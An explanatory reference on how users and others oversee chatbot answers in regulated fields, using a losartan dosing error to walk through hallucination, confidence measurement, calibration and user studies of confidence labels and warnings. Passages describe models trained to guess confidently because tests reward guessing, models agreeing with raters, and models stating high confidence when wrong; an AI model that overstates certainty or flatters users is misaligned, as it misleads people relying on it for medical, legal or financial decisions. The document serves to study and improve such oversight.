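# Human oversight of chatbots in regulated fields: how users judge and correct answers

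## What overseeing a chatbot's answer involves

Human oversight of a chatbot means that a person judges its answers and can correct the wrong ones before they do harm. People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT questions about medicines, legal rights and money that they would once have taken to a professional. One proposal is to let the person who asked judge the answer, with help from the chatbot, which gives a confidence level, adds a warning, explains its answer or cites a source. The user can then object if something looks wrong. Whether this protects anyone depends on a chain of events, which a single question about a pill can illustrate.

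### One question, five steps

Suppose a man takes 50 mg a day of losartan, a common prescription drug for high blood pressure. His readings at home are still high, so he asks a chatbot how high the dose can go. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 22% for information about treatments. Of those who use chatbots for health, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful and 5% find it unhelpful.

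The chatbot answers that the maximum dose is 150 mg once a day, which is wrong for this patient. Organon's *COZAAR (losartan potassium) tablets, for oral use* (2026), the US prescribing label for the original brand, sets the maximum for adults with high blood pressure at 100 mg. British product information, emc's *Losartan Potassium 50 mg film-coated tablets*, allows doses up to 150 mg for heart failure, so the answer would have been right for a patient with that condition. The starting dose also depends on the patient. Both documents recommend 25 mg if a patient may be short of fluid, for instance because of diuretics, and the British one suggests considering 25 mg for people over 75.

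**Trust feedback** is anything the chatbot shows alongside its answer to help a user decide whether to rely on it. It might be a percentage, a line about seeing a doctor, a few sentences of reasoning or a link. OpenAI says its GPT-5 models are more likely to hedge, ask follow-up questions and direct users to a professional when needed, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). A follow-up question such as "Do you take it for blood pressure or for heart failure?" would have helped here. A percentage would have helped only if it was calibrated, meaning that answers marked 90% sure are right about nine times in ten.

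Then the patient may or may not **check** the answer by testing it against something other than the answer itself. *Losartan*, a patient page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), advises patients always to check the packet or leaflet, and to ask a pharmacist or doctor if they are unsure. Even a conscientious check can fail. The man might search the product information for "150", find the figure in the paragraph on heart failure, and be wrongly reassured. A check can also lead a patient to reject a correct answer. If the chatbot had correctly answered 100 mg, a patient who saw 50 mg printed on his packet might have decided that the chatbot was wrong.

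If the check turns up a problem, the next step should be **correction**, in which the patient tells the chatbot, or the company that runs it, that the answer is wrong. He may or may not supply the right one. The chatbot may then revise its answer or repeat it. If the patient was mistaken, it may also drop a correct answer. He can instead phone the pharmacy, which resolves his own question but doesn't change the chatbot for the next person.

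The last step is the **effect**, which is what the patient does and what results. Losartan is a prescription drug, so a doctor and a pharmacist normally have a chance to catch a wrong dose before a patient takes it. This man, however, already has a packet of 50 mg tablets and can take three without asking anybody. According to the NHS page, too much losartan can be dangerous, and anyone who has taken more than the prescribed dose should urgently call 111, the health service's telephone line.

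### Why a wrong answer reads as well as a right one

Because of how language models work, even a careful reader is unlikely to notice the error from the text alone. A language model is a statistical program that produces text one piece at a time. Developers train it to predict the next word in a very large body of writing. When a user types a question, the model generates a likely continuation until the answer is complete.

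OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text used to train a language model doesn't label statements as true or false. The model sees examples of fluent language and has to approximate the pattern. Large models seldom make mistakes with spelling or brackets, which follow consistent rules, but a pet's birthday can't be worked out from other birthdays. A model that lacks such a fact can still produce a fluent sentence with the wrong content, which researchers call a hallucination. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all false.

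The fluency of an answer is poor evidence of its accuracy. The sentence "The maximum is 150 mg once a day" is wrong, but it reads as well as the correct one. *SafeGenChat* (Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues) makes the same point about sensitive subjects in general, noting that a model produces coherent text by predicting likely words rather than from any belief, yet users may take it as authoritative. The ordinary dose of a common drug appears in so many texts that a current model will probably get it right. The exceptions for heart failure or liver disease are likely to be a greater risk, since fewer texts cover them and the user may never have mentioned the condition.

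Later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests reward guessing. Most of them award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, so over thousands of questions it will outscore a model that abstains. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess confidently. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) attributes other errors to companies' use of human ratings in training, because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them.

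Sources disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of it across all inputs, while OpenAI denies that it is inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, which would seem to include declining to answer. For the man with the tablets, though, declining is very different from giving a false answer, since "I don't know, ask your pharmacist" would have sent him to the right place.

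### What makes a field regulated

Medicine, law and finance had safeguards against bad advice long before chatbots, and they take roughly three forms. The first is the licensed profession. ESCO's *Regulated professions*, part of the European Commission's classification of occupations, defines a profession as regulated if the law governs access to it, its scope of practice or its title. The second is product approval. The drug losartan, for example, has had US approval since 1995, and its label sets out who may take it, at what dose and with what warnings. The third is a duty that a firm owes its customers whatever product it sells. According to *About the Consumer Duty*, published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in Britain, a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes acting in good faith and avoiding foreseeable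 harm.

The FCA's handbook justifies such duties on the grounds that retail customers typically have a weak bargaining position, are susceptible to cognitive and behavioural biases, may lack experience or expertise, and often lack information that the firm has. Each of these is also a reason to doubt that the same customers can reliably catch a chatbot's mistakes. A safeguard that relies on the user's judgement is therefore likely to be weak in these fields, whatever the law turns out to require of it.

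### Who can oversee an answer

The patient is a **lay user**. He sees the answer when it matters, and he knows things about himself that others in the chain may not, such as which other tablets he took this morning. But he probably does not know that the dose depends on the diagnosis.

A pharmacist who asks the same chatbot the same question is a **professional user**. She is far better placed to notice that 150 mg is odd, has reference works at hand, and answers to a licensing body for what she tells the patient. But she may be short of time, and if she uses the chatbot to save time, checking every line reduces the saving.

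If a hospital or bank offers the chatbot, **the deployer's staff** can oversee it too. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its work, not the provider that develops it. Its staff can look across thousands of conversations and change the system, which no single user can do. How closely they watch varies a good deal. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, describes human roles ranging from operating the AI as a tool, through approving each action it prepares, to observing the outcomes while it acts within agreed limits. An approver can stop a bad answer before it reaches the customer, while an observer usually learns of it afterwards.

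Designers can also build oversight into a chatbot before anyone uses it. Aydin and colleagues' HIV chatbot uses a language model for low-risk questions, draws on a set of verified answers for riskier medical ones, and declines those it should not answer. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) distinguishes such built-in controls from what users do themselves, which he divides into verifying, refining, correcting and approving. Verifying differs from the other three because it does not change the output, but tells the user whether a change is needed.

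The regulator is the overseer furthest from the individual answer. It can set rules for a whole market and notice failures that no single firm would see, but it isn't present when someone acts on an answer, for example by taking a medicine. Mills warns that general-purpose chatbots could shape financial decisions without clear oversight, because British financial regulation applies to particular activities. The review found that around 26% of people trust such tools for financial advice, with limited awareness that formal routes to recourse will not apply. These lay users may be the only people overseeing the answers they receive.

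### Trust and reliance

Research on oversight makes finer distinctions than whether people trust a chatbot too much and need a warning or trust it too little and need reassurance. Most of its terms go back to *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of what was known about people working with autopilots and other automated systems. The review includes failures from too much trust and from too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them.

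Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguished it from reliance, writing that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". A person's beliefs about a system affect how much they trust it, that trust shapes what they intend to do, and they act on the intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere. The man may trust the chatbot and still do nothing because he sees his doctor tomorrow, or he may doubt it and take the extra tablets anyway because it is Sunday and the pharmacy is closed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) mentions saving time and reducing workload among the motives other than trust that lead people to rely on a system.

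For chatbots, reliance means acting on an answer or adopting it. Overreliance is adopting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance is adopting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, which requires the user to tell them apart. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system is merely complying, even though they will do well. This matters for safety because someone who accepts every answer catches no errors, however good their overall score. The review also concludes that measurements of trust do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately, so a survey in which users report healthy scepticism is weak evidence that they would have caught a wrong answer.

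Overreliance gets most of the attention, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that underreliance is understudied and can do as much harm. For example, underreliance is the more dangerous mistake when a newly pregnant patient taking losartan dismisses a chatbot's warning about the drug as a false alarm. Losartan can injure or kill a developing fetus, and the US label calls for stopping it as soon as possible once pregnancy is detected.

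### How many errors get through

How much can checking and correcting achieve when each step works only some of the time? The model below is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented:

Errors left after oversight = *e*(1 − *vdr*) + (1 − *e*)*vf*

Here *e* is the chatbot's error rate, and *v* is the share of answers that users check. The chance that a check finds an error is *d*, the chance that a found error is corrected is *r*, and the chance that a check overturns a correct answer is *f*. The first half of the formula covers the wrong answers that remain uncorrected, and the second half covers the correct answers that checks overturn.

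Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong and users check a quarter of all its answers. They find 60% of the errors in the answers they check and correct 90% of the errors they find, but they also change 2% of the right answers they check to wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong. Users check 25 of these, find 15 errors and correct 13 or 14. They also check 225 right answers and make four or five of them wrong. The error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%.

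That improvement is small mainly because users check so few answers. Even if they checked a random quarter of the answers and corrected every error they contained, 7.5% of all answers would still be wrong. If they checked every answer with their ordinary skill, the error rate would fall to 6.4%, but this would take four times the effort.

Trust feedback could, in theory, reduce errors without requiring users to check more answers. The formula assumes that users check right and wrong answers equally often. If a good confidence label drew their attention to the doubtful ones, so that they checked 60% of the wrong answers and about 21% of the right ones, they would still check a quarter of all answers, but the error rate would drop to 7.1%. A label that made wrong answers look safe would raise the error rate.

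The model treats all errors as equally bad, which they are not, and real users will not have fixed values of *d* or *f*. Checking removes more errors than it adds only while *edr* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which with these numbers means while the chatbot's error rate is above about 3.6%. If the chatbot were wrong only 2% of the time, users who checked every answer would raise the error rate to 2.9%. As chatbots improve, overseers therefore have to become better at not changing right answers.

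## How a chatbot's confidence in an answer is measured

A confidence label can help users find the doubtful answers only if the number behind it tends to be lower when the chatbot is wrong. Developers have four main ways of producing that number, which draw on different evidence and fail on different questions. A user who sees "90% sure" cannot tell from the figure alone which method produced it.

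| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a percentage | The question, usually with the model's answer | A number from 0 to 100 | One short request, or none if the answer already includes the number |
| Reading token probabilities | The probabilities the model computed while writing | The probability of the answer, or an average over its words | Almost nothing, if the provider releases them |
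| Sampling several answers | The same question, perhaps ten times | A measure of disagreement | Ten answers instead of one, plus the comparison |
| Scoring by a second model | The question, the answer and any source document | A score for the answer or for each part of it | One or more requests to another model |

### Asking the model for a percentage

The simplest method is to ask the chatbot how confident it is. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) first gave the model a multiple-choice medical question and asked for an explanation and an answer. In a second request, they showed it the question and its own answer, and asked for only a certainty score from 0 to 100. This method works with any chatbot, even if the provider reveals nothing about the model's internal calculations.

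When a chatbot states its confidence as a percentage, it predicts a likely number the same way it predicts a likely dose, and nothing in the procedure ties that number to the chance of error. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 test of nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models stated their confidence in multiples of five, and nearly all the figures were above 80%. GPT-3.5 typically gave 100% but was right about 60% of the time.

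Even in newer models, stated confidence can be a poor guide to correctness. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a task about guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high number mainly indicated which model had answered.

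### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. After "The maximum dose is", it might give 100 a probability of 0.7 and 150 a probability of 0.2. Software can read the probability of the chosen token. In a multiple-choice test, this is the probability of the letter chosen (A, B, C or D). For a longer answer, a common measure is the average of the logarithms of all its tokens' probabilities.

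The probabilities a model assigns to the answer options often contain information that its stated percentage lacks. In the licensing-exam test, Bentegeac's team found that the probability was often spread over several options when a model answered wrongly, but was usually almost all on one option when it answered correctly.

A chatbot's confidence is harder to measure in ordinary conversation than in an exam. In a sentence such as "The maximum is 150 mg once a day", only one number matters, and an average over the whole sentence can hide a low probability for that number. A model can also split its probability between "100 mg" and "a hundred milligrams", which makes it look uncertain even though the two answers mean the same thing. And if a model has thoroughly learned a false fact, it gives the false answer a high probability.

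Token probabilities are also not always available. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) note that Anthropic's models and some reasoning models from OpenAI and Google do not provide them. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which returned only the chosen token's probability, so they could not see how close the next most likely token was.

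### Sampling several answers

A third approach is to put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and see whether the answers agree. Comparing the wording would exaggerate the disagreement, since one fact can take many forms. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore compared meanings. Software sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing, and calculates

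*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Suppose that 7 of 10 answers give the maximum dose of losartan as 100 mg and 3 give it as 500 mg. Then *H* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. The score describes the question and not any one answer, so a patient who happened to see 500 mg would get the same 0.61 as one who saw 100 mg.

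If all ten answers say 150 mg, there is one group with *p* = 1, and *H* = 0, the same score that ten correct answers would get. The method therefore cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are arbitrary and so tend to vary from one attempt to the next.

Chatbots often repeat the same wrong answer when asked a question several times, though the measured rate depends on what counts as the same answer. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a small model, Llama 3 8B, gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading test. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY grouped answers by meaning instead, and found that all the answers fell into one group for between 39% and 99% of hallucinated questions, depending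 on the dataset. The 99% came from financial texts full of similar names and nearby figures.

The grouping may partly explain this. BNY's software treated two answers as equivalent if their numerical representations were close enough, and changing a digit barely changes a sentence's representation. If software put "100 mg" and "500 mg" in the same group, the 0.61 above would become zero. Token probabilities revealed some of the repeated mistakes, but in 21% to 56% of these cases, depending on the dataset, the model's token-level uncertainty was lower than for a typical sound answer.

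Answers can also disagree without any of them being wrong. One question in the BNY tests was how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A split between 100 mg and 150 mg for losartan might likewise reflect the two diagnoses.

### Scoring by a second model

In the fourth method, another model, or the same model in a fresh conversation, scores the finished answer. Goh and Mueller built their version, CONSTRUCT, for software that extracts facts from documents into named fields, such as the date and total of an invoice. CONSTRUCT sends five requests at once, so scoring takes about as long as the slowest one.

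One request describes the answer as the work of an untrustworthy AI assistant. The scoring model must first argue, in at most 300 words, why the answer might be wrong, then give its confidence from 0 to 100. Under another, the model scores every field, with a cap of 50 for anything it cannot verify. Under a third, it gives each field one of five ratings, from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect", which software converts to numbers. Under the last two, it lists doubtful fields before rating the whole answer. Listed fields then count as 0.1 and the others as 0.9.

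CONSTRUCT combines numerical field scores into a document score using their harmonic mean, *n* / Σ(1/*S*), so a single low score can pull down the result. In the paper's invoice example, the four fields score 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98. Their harmonic mean is about 0.10, while their ordinary average is 0.54. CONSTRUCT then averages the harmonic mean with the ratings of the whole document.

Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT by using the small model GPT-4.1-mini to score the outputs of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on four sets of documents. For every model and set, CONSTRUCT separated faulty documents from sound ones better than a single request to a judging model did. It also did better than token probabilities wherever those were available. Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, which has helped finance and insurance companies adopt the method, and they wrote or cleaned the test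 sets themselves, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

The paper describes workflows in which staff review only 1–5% of cases. But GPT-5 got every field right in only 30% of the insurance claims and 70% of the financial texts. At those error rates, staff who reviewed 5% of documents would miss most of the ones with errors, however good the confidence scores were. The tests may be harder than a firm's daily work.

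The method also suits extraction because the scoring model can check the answer against the source document. If a user asked about losartan without providing a document, the scoring model would have to rely on what it learned in training. If it learned from texts similar to those used to train the answering model, it may make the same mistake.

### Calibration and its arithmetic

Whichever method produces the number, researchers can test it only against many answers whose correctness they know. The usual measure of calibration is the **expected calibration error** (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

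ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |share rightᵦ − average confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *n* is the total. Suppose a chatbot states 90% confidence in 60 answers and gets 45 of them (75%) right. It states 60% confidence in another 40 and gets 22 (55%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. A model that is right 95% of the time but always states 85% confidence has an ECE of 0.10, even though it is underconfident. Boie and colleagues write that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one in ten decisions is confidently wrong, but that doesn't follow.

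An average error can also hide differences between confidence levels. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an average error of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 on one task. Among answers with the highest confidence, however, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008, while Gemini's was still 0.12. Users are most likely to leave those answers unchecked, so GPT-5.2's confidence label would have been much safer to rely on for that task.

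ECE also changes with the choice of bins. Some researchers prefer the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins, and a model's expected score is best when *p* equals its true chance of being right.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Calibration error doesn't measure how well confidence labels separate right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that is right nine times in ten and labels every answer 90% has a calibration error of zero, but a user with time to check only a quarter of its answers would have to pick them at random because the labels are all the same. If an equally accurate chatbot labeled every right answer 99% and every wrong one 97%, it would be overconfident, but the user could find every mistake by checking only the answers labeled 97%.

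The usual measure of how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones is the **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study of the Spanish medical residency exam, reports both AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE) because AUROC measures only ranking, while ECE measures how closely confidence matches accuracy on average.

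Developers can often correct a model's calibration easily, but with little other benefit. The standard method divides the model's raw scores by a single constant, which makes all its probabilities less extreme. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) applied this method to two overconfident open models and removed most of their calibration error. Even so, withholding the least confident answers substantially helped only the most accurate model.

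The better a confidence measure ranks correct answers above wrong ones, the less checking a user has to do. In Bentegeac and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, the model's stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.70 and its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.87. Out of 1,000 answers, about 110 were wrong. A user who checked every answer below the best cut-off for stated percentages would check about 384 answers, including 81 of the wrong ones. Using the best cut-off for token probabilities, the user would check about 283 answers, including 96 of the wrong ones. The team chose the cut-offs on the same questions, so results on new questions would probably be somewhat worse.

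### What current models achieve

Medicine has the most measurements of chatbot confidence. Boie and colleagues asked six models the same 2,000 exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, 0.060, and GPT-5 had 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, with 90.4% right, but its error was 0.094 because it was overconfident. GPT-4o had the highest error, 0.127. Averaged over the models, the error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With only 100 questions per specialty, some of that spread must be chance, but a single figure for all of medicine would still be of little help to a user judging a particular answer.

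Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, drew 500 questions from the same collection and found GPT-5 slightly underconfident, while GPT-4o and its smaller version were overconfident. They then replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some of the five models kept choosing wrong options with high confidence. Real patients often leave out the fact that decides the answer, so this test is probably closer to their situation than an ordinary exam.

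*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models with questions about a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. When the models had the whole folder to search, their accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 80.5%. Sánchez, who works at the company Toryx, reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. On a simpler quiz about charts, GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time. A model that always states about 98% confidence will look well calibrated on an easy test and overconfident on a hard one.

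Measurements on legal questions are harder to find. Pawar and colleagues used a set of 200 questions that mixes law with finance. On GPT-5.4's answers, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance. The best of their 13 methods, which combined token probabilities from ten samples, reached 0.72.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence percentages that 15 models stated on 200 general questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103 (lower is better), and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones. The recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite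 had the worst score, 0.367.

Confidence figures from different methods are not interchangeable. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) applied several confidence measures to the same conversations with small open models. After one more message from the user, calibration error fell for the percentage the model stated but rose for a score based on token probabilities. A provider that advertises "calibrated confidence" therefore needs to state which method it used and whether it tested beyond the first reply.

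### Why models guess

Some of the overconfidence comes from training. In the first stage, when a model learns to predict text, training penalises it for probabilities that are too high or too low. Kalai and colleagues show that this pushes the model towards calibration, since a model that could improve its predictions by scaling its probabilities up or down is not fully trained. They reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after this stage but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

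A model can be well calibrated after the first stage of training and still make errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Calibration provides a usable signal of doubt, but later training can damage it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that training on example answers tends to keep confidence calibrated, while optimising for reward leads to overconfidence.

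Tests that reward guessing add to the problem. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave partial credit. They propose telling the model in each question how sure it must be. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

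*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. Take a model that is 70% likely to be right about a dose. Under ordinary grading it expects 0.7 points from answering and should always answer. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, so it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 and should decline.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake could do, and a higher threshold also means withholding more correct answers. The scheme also requires the model to estimate *p* reasonably well. If the model learned the wrong dose in training and estimates *p* at 95%, it will still answer.

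## How people read confidence labels and warnings

Even a confidence score that ranks answers well helps only if users understand it and act on it. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of losartan might show "85% confident" or a reminder that AI can make mistakes below the answer, colour the doubtful words, or open with "I'm not sure, but". Researchers have tested each of these on members of the public. The effects were mostly small, and some of the measures that made people warier of wrong answers may also have made them reject right ones.

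### Four readings of "85% confident"

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies from 2025 by researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Meta. In the first, the researchers interviewed eight regular users of AI tools, aged 16 to 29, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confident" meant.

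Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right, which is what the methods in the previous section are meant to estimate. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate. This second reading is more reassuring, because the patient can assume that the dose is in the accurate part.

A third reading was that the percentage showed how closely the answer matched its source. An answer that copied 150 mg from the paragraph on heart failure would deserve a high score in that sense and still be wrong for the man with the tablets. One interviewee thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified its answer, and said of checking it herself, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

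Several interviewees switched between these readings within an hour. The interviews covered only eight young Americans, so they can't show how common each reading is, but they do show that a percentage on its own needs explaining. Most interviewees preferred percentages to "high" or "low" because numbers seemed more exact. One said he would want 100% confidence for a question about a drug, which a well-calibrated chatbot could seldom report.

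In the second study, a survey of 1,000 US adults who use chatbots at least monthly, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure of an answer about health. The figures were 77% for legal matters, 72% for financial planning, and 42% for role-play and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways to check an answer. About 95% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy themselves.

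### An experiment with random labels

For the third study, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The user asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2 kg block accelerates under a force of 4 newtons, or what dose of labetalol, another blood-pressure drug, doctors recommend. The paper calls the topic of the block question mathematics. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. One group saw the answer alone, and the others saw it with one of five indicators.

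| Indicator | High-confidence version | Low-confidence version |
|---|---|---|
| Label under the answer | "High confidence" | "Low confidence" |
| Speech bubble under the answer | The same, more prominent | The same, more prominent |
| Percentage | 85% | 30% |
| Source icons with a phrase in the answer | For example, that plant experts agree | For example, that few sources give the same instructions |
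| Source icons alone | No confidence signal | No confidence signal |

Participants saw a high or low confidence label at random, so a wrong answer was as likely to be labelled "high" as a right one. They rated the answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Answers labelled high confidence averaged 3.77 and those labelled low averaged 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. The random label therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Both differences were small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation.

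The errors were obvious to anyone who knew the subject. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and multiplication where division was needed. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose five times too high and a daily maximum of 7,400 mg instead of 2,400 mg. Even so, the average wrong answer scored closer to "mostly accurate" than to "partially accurate".

The type of indicator made hardly any difference. Source icons alone scored 3.79 for perceived accuracy, while the bubble and the percentage both scored 3.66, and no two indicators differed reliably. The plain label and the source icons scored slightly higher on trust than the percentage, although the interviewees had mostly preferred percentages. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, trust rose by 0.45 points for correct answers and fell by 1.42 for incorrect ones, and the differences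 between indicators were no longer detectable.

Trust also fell further among people who had seen a high-confidence signal (0.57 points on average) than among those who had seen a low one (0.41). Warren and colleagues interpret this as a penalty for confident mistakes and suggest that labels should err on the side of caution. But part of the extra fall may have occurred because high-confidence signals had raised trust beforehand, so it had further to drop.

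Because the labels were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence that a label changes a first impression. It can't show whether labels help people catch errors, since these labels didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Participants also rated a stranger's conversation and didn't have to act on it. A person deciding how many tablets to take might pay more or less attention to the label than they did.

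Warren and colleagues found no significant interaction between the label and correctness, so the two effects should roughly add up. If every right answer had carried a "high" label and every wrong one a "low" label, the gap between them would have been about 0.3 points instead of 0.15, and wrong answers would still have averaged about 3.5. People who learned over months that a label was reliable might give it more weight, but each participant in this experiment saw only one label.

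The paper's results give little support to its conclusion that confidence indicators seemed less effective for medical topics. Participants rated the drug answers as less accurate than the others whatever the label, but the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly by topic. Some of the lower ratings may be because every version of the drug answer ended by recommending a healthcare professional, which the gardening and physics answers did not do.

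### Warnings

A fixed warning such as "AI can make mistakes" can make users more cautious in general, but it can't direct them to the answers that need checking because it is the same under every answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller information about risks works better.

The 500 US participants formed five groups. One group saw only the standard line, below sample conversations. The other four worked through cards that each named a risk, showed a health conversation that went wrong, and explained what was wrong with the reply. Two of these groups read about the risks of language models in general, and two read about risks specific to health. Within each pair, one group also read how the models work and why this leads to errors. All 500 participants then went through the same five health conversations, with replies that GPT-5.2 wrote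 in January 2026.

The cards lowered trust. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.13 in the group with the standard line and 2.73 in the other four groups, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (*d* = −0.45). Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones (*d* = −0.26). Explaining how the models work may have lowered it a little further, but that result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

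Contrary to Zhou and colleagues' prediction, the cards did not make people surer about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence in that decision averaged 3.97 with the standard line and 3.85 with the cards, which is not a reliable difference. The participants' written comments may explain why. Many wrote that they would verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Some concluded that AI cannot be trusted.

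The effects also depended on what participants already knew about AI, which the researchers measured with two quiz questions. In the group with the standard line, people who knew the least trusted chatbots the most and were the most certain about when to rely on them. The cards brought the least-informed participants' trust closer to that of better-informed people. Confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot rose only among participants who already knew more, and fell most among those who least enjoy analytical thinking.

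These comparisons were exploratory, and two questions are a crude test of knowledge. The result for confidence (*p* = 0.001) is fairly solid, but the one for trust (*p* = 0.033) could be due to chance because the researchers ran about ten such tests. If the pattern holds, these warnings help people who are already informed to decide, but only increase doubt among those who most need help.

It is also unclear whether the lower trust would have prevented any mistakes. Participants had to read several examples of chatbots failing just before they answered questions about trust, and they never had to accept or reject a chatbot's answer. Every group saw some kind of warning, so the experiment also didn't measure the effect of the standard line by itself.

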